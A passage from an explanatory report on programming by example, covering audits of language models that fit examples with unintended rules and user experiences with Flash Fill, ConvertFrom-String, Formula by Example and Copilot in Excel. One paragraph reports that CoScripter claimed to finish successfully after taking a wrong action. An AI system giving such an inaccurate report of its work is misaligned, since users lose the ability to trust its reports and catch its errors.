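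A model can also find the right rule and still produce a wrong grid. When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, o3 stated the intended rule in 40% of cases but produced the correct grid in only 29%, often because it misread the picture. Turning a correct rule into code would at least prevent careless mistakes in applying it.

People who had solved the same puzzles relied on unintended or incorrect rules in about 7% of their correct answers, compared with 27% for o3. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave. All three models date from 2025, and Beger and colleagues didn't test newer ones.

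More test grids catch more of these errors. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with three examples and ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It got at least one right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. So in about 70% of the puzzles, it would have looked right or wrong depending on which test grid it was given.

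The models in that study produced grids without stating a rule, so the results don't show whether a model that failed had inferred the wrong rule or misapplied the right one. The researchers had to correct 6.2% of the puzzles that their software first generated, because the rule was inconsistent or the three examples were ambiguous.

Mondorf and colleagues found a large benefit from more examples. They trained a small neural network on the puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it got all ten test grids right in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, that figure rose to 58%. Each added example showed the rule being applied, unlike most of the examples in Du's experiment. But few spreadsheet users would supply 24 examples, and this network doesn't produce a program people can read.

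*PotARCin* (2026) extends this kind of audit beyond whether a model produces the right grid. It tests five uses of a rule, and its materials include pairs of grids with plausible errors. The aim is to expose models that get the right answers without the understanding those answers suggest.

### What a reader could see

The failures in these audits look different in the code. Suppose a user wants a program that finds each athlete's longest jump from a list of attempts, and gives two examples. Attempts of 6.1, 6.4 and 6.8 should give 6.8, and 5.9, 6.0 and 6.3 should give 6.3. The three Python programs below fit both examples.

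```python
def lookup(jumps):
    if jumps == [6.1, 6.4, 6.8]: return 6.8
    if jumps == [5.9, 6.0, 6.3]: return 6.3

def last(jumps):
    return jumps[-1]

def largest(jumps):
    return max(jumps)
```

The table shows what they do with two new athletes. The "X" marks a foul.

| Attempts | lookup | last | largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7, 7.0, 6.5 | nothing | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 6.1, X, 6.4 | nothing | 6.4 | error |

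**Lookup tables and hard-coded constants.** A reader can see what is wrong with `lookup` just by reading the code, which contains the examples and no rule. The program for initials that always writes "A" has the same fault on a smaller scale. Some of the rules in Beger and colleagues' collection also treat each demonstration as a separate case. In one shape-completion puzzle, o3 ignored the grey template it was supposed to use and chose the final shape by counting coloured cells.

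Constants are harder to judge when they might belong in the program. A tax formula needs the tax rate, so a reader who sees 0.2 in it has to know whether the rate is 20% or the number just happened to fit the examples. A longer program may contain more such numbers to look up.

The program `last` follows a plausible rule, but not the one the user intended, and nothing in its text looks suspicious. It fits both examples because each athlete improved with every attempt, so the last jump was also the longest. To spot the error, a reader has to know that the user wants the longest jump, and then think of an athlete whose last jump was shorter than an earlier one. Checking the outputs may not reveal the error either, since 6.5 is a plausible jump length and `last` happens to be right for the athlete with a foul.

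Du's shortcuts and most of the unintended rules for grids belong here. A reader who knows the subject can easily spot some of them. For example, if she knows that the colour numbers are arbitrary, she can reject any rule that sorts by them. Others are plausible, such as one that Claude used in a puzzle about overlapping shapes. It took the bottom shape to be the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because the shapes above hide parts of the bottom one, but it could fail if a thin, hollow frame lay on top. According to Beger and colleagues, the rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so testing it on all of them would not have exposed the flaw.

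**A correct rule that breaks on unforeseen inputs.** `largest` does what the user had in mind, but it stops with an error when an attempt is recorded as "X". The result is worse if the spreadsheet stores every attempt as text, because Python places letters after digits and the program returns "X" as the longest jump. A reader who approves the rule has understood it correctly. To foresee these failures, she would also have to know what people type into the column, which the program doesn't show.

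The audits contain little evidence about this kind of failure because researchers usually draw test inputs from the same source as the examples, in the same format, so blanks, fouls and typing errors don't appear. The work on ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to an exception, because a game there can introduce something new at any point. When Zeng and colleagues switched off the safeguard that stops a plan after a wrong prediction, 58% of the system's actions in the ten hardest games came after its program had made a wrong prediction in the same plan.

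None of these audits measured how often people spot each kind of failure. Du's study had no human participants, and Zheng and colleagues ran their tests by computer. The user studies of error detection counted wrong programs that people accepted, or wrong values that they left in a table, but didn't sort the errors by kind of failure. People probably catch lookup tables most often, but that is a guess based on how the programs look.

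The closest thing to a measurement comes from four of the researchers who judged the rules for grids. They independently sorted the same 192 rules, and any two agreed on only about 85% of them on average, even with plenty of practice and the designers' own statement of the intended rule to compare with. A user has neither. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because two judges can overlook the same fault.

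### Whether longer programs fail more often

The Occam bound gives a weaker guarantee for a longer program that fits the same examples. That doesn't mean longer programs fail more often in practice, and the audits don't show that they do.

In Du's experiment, the longer programs did better on strings that triggered both rules. The two-rule solutions that the search program found were right on about 51% of these strings, compared with 0.4% for its one-rule solutions. A search that prefers short programs will pick the shortcut whenever the examples allow one. But Du acknowledges that the comparison changes the examples as well as the program length. The example that ruled out the short program also gave extra information about the intended one.

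Rules for grids that fail on new inputs can be short or long. One of o3's unintended rules was to delete the most frequent colour. Another, which fitted the demonstrations for a puzzle about extracting one copy of a repeated pattern, had five steps. It removed the background from every row, found the shortest repeating stretch of each row, cut the rows to match, dropped the empty ones, and then looked for a repeating block from top to bottom. Beger and colleagues suggest that models produce rules like this after simpler patterns have failed. If so, a long and peculiar rule for a simple-looking task is a reason for suspicion, but the researchers didn't measure the length of the rules or compare it with how often they failed.

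Zheng and colleagues don't break down their results by length either. To test the question properly, a researcher would have to keep the examples the same, collect programs of different lengths that fit them, and run all the programs on the same new inputs. Du's language would suit such a test, since a computer can list all its short programs. The result might still differ for Python, where some programs are longer because they handle the blanks and fouls that shorter ones ignore.

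## Reports from tools in everyday use

Office software has included programming by example since 2013, and users, reviewers and developers have written about how these tools handle real data. Their reports are weak evidence about whether people can check the learned programs, because people can complain only about the errors they notice. None of the reports includes a count of the errors that users missed, and many describe one person's experience.

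### Flash Fill and its early critic

Flash Fill shows the user a column of results and no program. According to Microsoft's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, early demonstrations took several clicks and a lot of setup, and the designers then simplified the feature for people with no technical background. ICAEW's *Excel tip of the week 411 revisiting flash fill*, a guide from an accountancy institute, describes a small menu that appears after a fill and lets the user undo it or highlight the cells that Flash Fill generated. The highlighting shows the user which cells to check but doesn't identify the doubtful ones.

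In a 2012 comment, John Walkenbach, a well-known author of Excel textbooks, predicted after some preliminary tests that many users would look at a few filled cells and "just assume that it worked" (quoted by Le and colleagues). He expected most of the data to be fine but warned of "exceptions that you don't notice unless you examine the results very carefully" (quoted by Mayer and colleagues).

He was right that such exceptions exist, and "A. King" in a column of shortened names is one. But his claim about users was one expert's prediction. In the later FlashProg experiment, people did leave errors in extracted data, but they used a different tool, and the researchers had chosen the files for their ambiguities. Neither source shows how often Flash Fill users miss an exception.

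### ConvertFrom-String and the program nobody could read

In September 2014, Microsoft released a preview of ConvertFrom-String, a tool for PowerShell, the command language many system administrators use. The user marks a few records in a text file, and the tool learns a program that extracts the rest. In PowerShell Magazine's *Using the ConvertFrom-String cmdlet to parse structured text* (2014), the reviewer welcomed it as a way to avoid regular expressions, which they found easier to write than to read.

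Other outside experts praised the tool. But Mayer and colleagues report that some complained they could not see what it was doing when they needed to find a fault, and that Microsoft responded by adding an option that prints the learned program.

*ConvertFrom-String* (2014), a post by Ted Hart of Microsoft Research, shows what the option prints for a short list of names and addresses. Hart marks two people as examples. The tool learns that a person's record begins with two capitalised words at the start of a line, so it also treats "Los Angeles" and "San Diego" as people. After he adds Los Angeles as an example of a city, the results look right in a table.

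A detailed list of the same results shows two more errors. The program gives Randolph LaBelle's name as "3456 Third Ave" and Hannah McStorey's as "8901 Pine St". It looks for a line that ends in two words, each with a capital only at the start. "LaBelle" and "McStorey" each have a second capital, so the program skips those lines and takes the street addresses instead. Hart had pointed out this assumption before the errors appeared, when he explained the printed program line by line. Reading the program worked for him, but he came from the organisation that built the technology.

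Stephen Owen, an outside expert, had more trouble. In *Walkthrough Part two* (FoxDeploy, 2015), he extracted five companies and their account codes from a small web page. After two examples, the tool returned only three of the five. He printed the program and wrote, "if you can read that you're a better man than me". Mayer and colleagues quote this as "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

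Owen found the fault anyway. The codes in his examples were ABC and DEF, but those of the missing companies were 123 and 456, so he added an example with digits. The label "ALL CAPS", which appears several times in the printed program, points to the same fault, but he doesn't say whether it helped him. He recommended the tool warmly, partly because it had cut a script of more than 60 lines to 13. His remark shows that one experienced user could not follow one program from a preview version, but not how many others could have followed it or whether being unable to read it put people off.

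Other users met similar faults. Petri's *PowerShell 5.0 Tutorial* describes a program that the tool learned from a single reply in the output of "ping", a command that measures network delays. The program misread some other replies because their times had two digits. Hart's two examples each contained one digit followed by nine spaces, and the program learned from them missed lines with two digits followed by eight spaces.

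Microsoft's *Use the new PowerShell cmdlet ConvertFrom-String to parse KLIST Kerberos ticket output* advises adding examples if the output doesn't look correct. That works for an error that is easy to see, such as a street address in a column of names. It works less well for another error Hart mentions, in which a program shortened the network status "TIME_WAIT" to "WAIT". A user could miss that error because "WAIT" could pass for a status. Missing records are even harder to notice, since they leave no wrong cell in the output. Owen could see that two of five companies were missing, but he might not have noticed two missing from 5,000.

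### Why earlier systems did not catch on

Researchers had heard complaints like these before ConvertFrom-String existed. In *Why PBD Systems Fail* (2008), Lau tried to explain why so few people used systems that learn from demonstrations. A magazine published a later version as *Why Programming-By-Demonstration Systems Fail* (2009). Lau drew on user studies and informal feedback about three systems she and her colleagues had built, but gave no figures for how common each problem was.

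Users of SMARTedit found some of its terms arcane, such as "CharWeight" for bold text. They also wanted summaries of whole tasks, such as "delete all hyperlinks", instead of a series of small editing commands. When an instruction was wrong, they wanted to correct it directly, but they had to give more examples instead.

Another system, Sheepdog, learned to fix the settings on Windows computers by recording experts at work. It stored what it learned as a statistical model, and users could find out what a procedure would do only by running it. System administrators feared that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau argues that even 99% accuracy won't keep users' trust if the remaining 1% can be destructive. Checking the outputs afterwards would not prevent such damage.

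CoScripter, the third system, recorded tasks on web pages as a list of steps in plain English, which users could read and edit. The computer had to interpret each step and sometimes chose the wrong action. One wrong action in the middle of a script usually made the later steps go wrong, yet CoScripter reported that it had finished successfully. Lau observed that few users watched closely enough to notice. A user could have read and approved every step of such a script without finding the fault, because it was in how the computer interpreted the words.

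People avoided these tools partly because the programs were unreadable, but also because the tools were inconvenient. Users had to open a separate editor to use SMARTedit, which they thought was too much trouble for a quick edit. Some CoScripter users said that finding the right script took longer than doing the task by hand. Flash Fill avoided these problems by working inside Excel, and it reached a mass market without showing users its programs.

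### Formulas that users can see and edit

Some later tools show more than a column of results. Microsoft's *Transform Data by Example* describes an Excel add-in that can return several programs that fit the user's examples. The user can preview each program's results, or pin one program and compare it with another. As with FlashProg's menus, this helps only if the programs give different results on rows the user looks at.

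Excel's Formula by Example writes an ordinary spreadsheet formula. In *More on Formula by Example*, Solodkin (2023) explains that users can change, copy and reuse a formula, whereas Flash Fill produces fixed text that they can't apply to new data. Formula by Example finds formulas with an extended version of Flash Fill's search method.

Hurst (2025), in *Formula by Example*, tried it on a column of names. After he typed three sets of initials, Excel proposed this formula:

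```
=LEFT([@Name]) & MID([@Name], FIND(" ", [@Name]) + 1, 1)
```

The formula joins the first letter of the name to the character after the first space. The table shows why Hurst advises readers to review such a formula for all possible entries before applying it.

| Name | Result |
|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace | AL |
| Ada King Lovelace | AK |
| Ada Lovelace, typed with two spaces | A, followed by a space |
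| Plato | an error |

The error is easy to see, but "AK" looks like any other pair of initials. The formula gives the user a clue that the results don't, because the words "first space" may remind her that some names have more than one space. But she has to know what FIND does and think about names that aren't in her table yet.

A comment under Solodkin's post shows that some people can find faults in learned programs by reading them. The commenter, KlaasVaak, criticised the formulas in Microsoft's own demonstrations, including one that numbered the rows of a table with `=ROW()-1`. This works if the headings are in the first row of the sheet, but if someone inserts two rows above the table, the numbering starts at 3. KlaasVaak suggested subtracting the row number of the headings instead of 1, and warned that the formulas for names would fail on less regular names. However, one knowledgeable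 reader's comment doesn't show what most users would notice. Other commenters praised the feature, asked how to turn it off or suggested changes.

Google Sheets has a similar feature called Smart Fill. Google's *Use Smart Fill in Sheets to automate data entry* tells users to click a cell to see the formula, so a user who looks only at the column won't see it.

### Assistants built on language models

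Tools have not consistently moved toward showing users a formula. Google also offers an enhanced Smart Fill that uses its Gemini language model. Given at least three example rows with two different values among them, it predicts the rest of the column. Google explains how to view the suggested values and accept or reject them, but mentions no formula. A formula could often handle some of the suggested uses, such as extracting phone numbers, but no simple formula exists for others, such as sorting customer feedback by theme. A user who accepts predicted values has no rule to read and no assurance that the same rule produced every value, so she has to check the column of answers, as with Flash Fill in 2013.

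Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, more often leaves formulas in the spreadsheet. *Faster formula writing with formula completion in Excel for Windows* (Solodkin, 2025) describes a feature that suggests a formula when the user types an equals sign, and shows a preview of the result and a short description of the formula's purpose. The feature works from headings and nearby cells instead of examples. The user still has to compare the description with the formula, as with any English description of a program.

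Copilot can also carry out longer tasks in a workbook. Mynavi News' *2月のExcel新機能まとめ、Copilot Chatがローカルのファイルに対応* (2026) reports that Copilot's Agent Mode uses Excel's ordinary formulas, tables and charts, which the user can edit, and shows its reasons as it works. Infobae's *Copilot para Excel añade vista previa de celdas* (2026) describes a preview of the cells that Copilot plans to change, which the user can approve or adjust. The preview helps protect data elsewhere in the workbook, but Copilot can still enter a wrong formula in the cells the user meant to change.

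Microsoft also tried a function, COPILOT(), that let users write a plain-language request inside a formula. TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* (2026) reports that the company withdrew it before a full public launch. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) advised users to convert their results to fixed values before the shutdown date of 14 September. This would preserve the answers but leave users without a procedure that would work on new rows.

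Copilot can also learn a procedure from examples or a demonstration. TecnoAndroid's *Excel, Copilot ora pulisce i dati e crea skill riutilizzabili* (2026) describes two features from October 2026 that do this. With Skill Builder, the user describes a task and supplies examples of earlier work. With Skill Recorder, she does the task while Copilot records each step. Both produce a "skill" that she can run again. The article doesn't say whether she can read or edit the skill. Being able to do so matters more for a procedure she plans to reuse than for a column she fills once.

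All of these descriptions come from the tools' makers or from news sites. They cover what users can look at, but not whether users look or what they find.

### One job or every month

Suppose a user has 30 names to shorten and will never run the program again. The program only has to be right for those 30 names, so she can check it without seeing it if she compares every result with the original name and recognises any that are wrong.

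A user is unlikely to read every row of a long table. If a random 1% of the results are wrong, a user who reads 40 rows has a 67% chance of seeing no errors.

Reusing a program causes trouble even for a user who checks all its output, because some of the inputs don't exist yet. Suppose Owen's first file had contained only the three companies with letters in their codes. The program he got from two examples would have returned all three, and he could have checked every row and found no fault. If the next month's file added the two companies with digits in their codes, the program would return only the same three, with no blank row or error message to show that any were missing. If the results went straight into another system, people might never look at them.

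Flash Fill limits this risk because it produces fixed text, so its program doesn't run on later rows unless the user fills the column again. Hurst counts the fixed text as a drawback because the results don't update when the data changes. If someone corrects a name, for example, the old initials can remain beside it. Formula by Example keeps its results up to date by running the formula on rows that people add later, so its users have more reason to read the program than Flash Fill users do.

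Automatic checks can replace some of the reading. For example, comparing the number of companies in each file with the number in the results would have caught Owen's missing records. But it wouldn't catch "AK", because every name would still have a result. To catch that, someone would have to think of names with more than one space and add a check for them.
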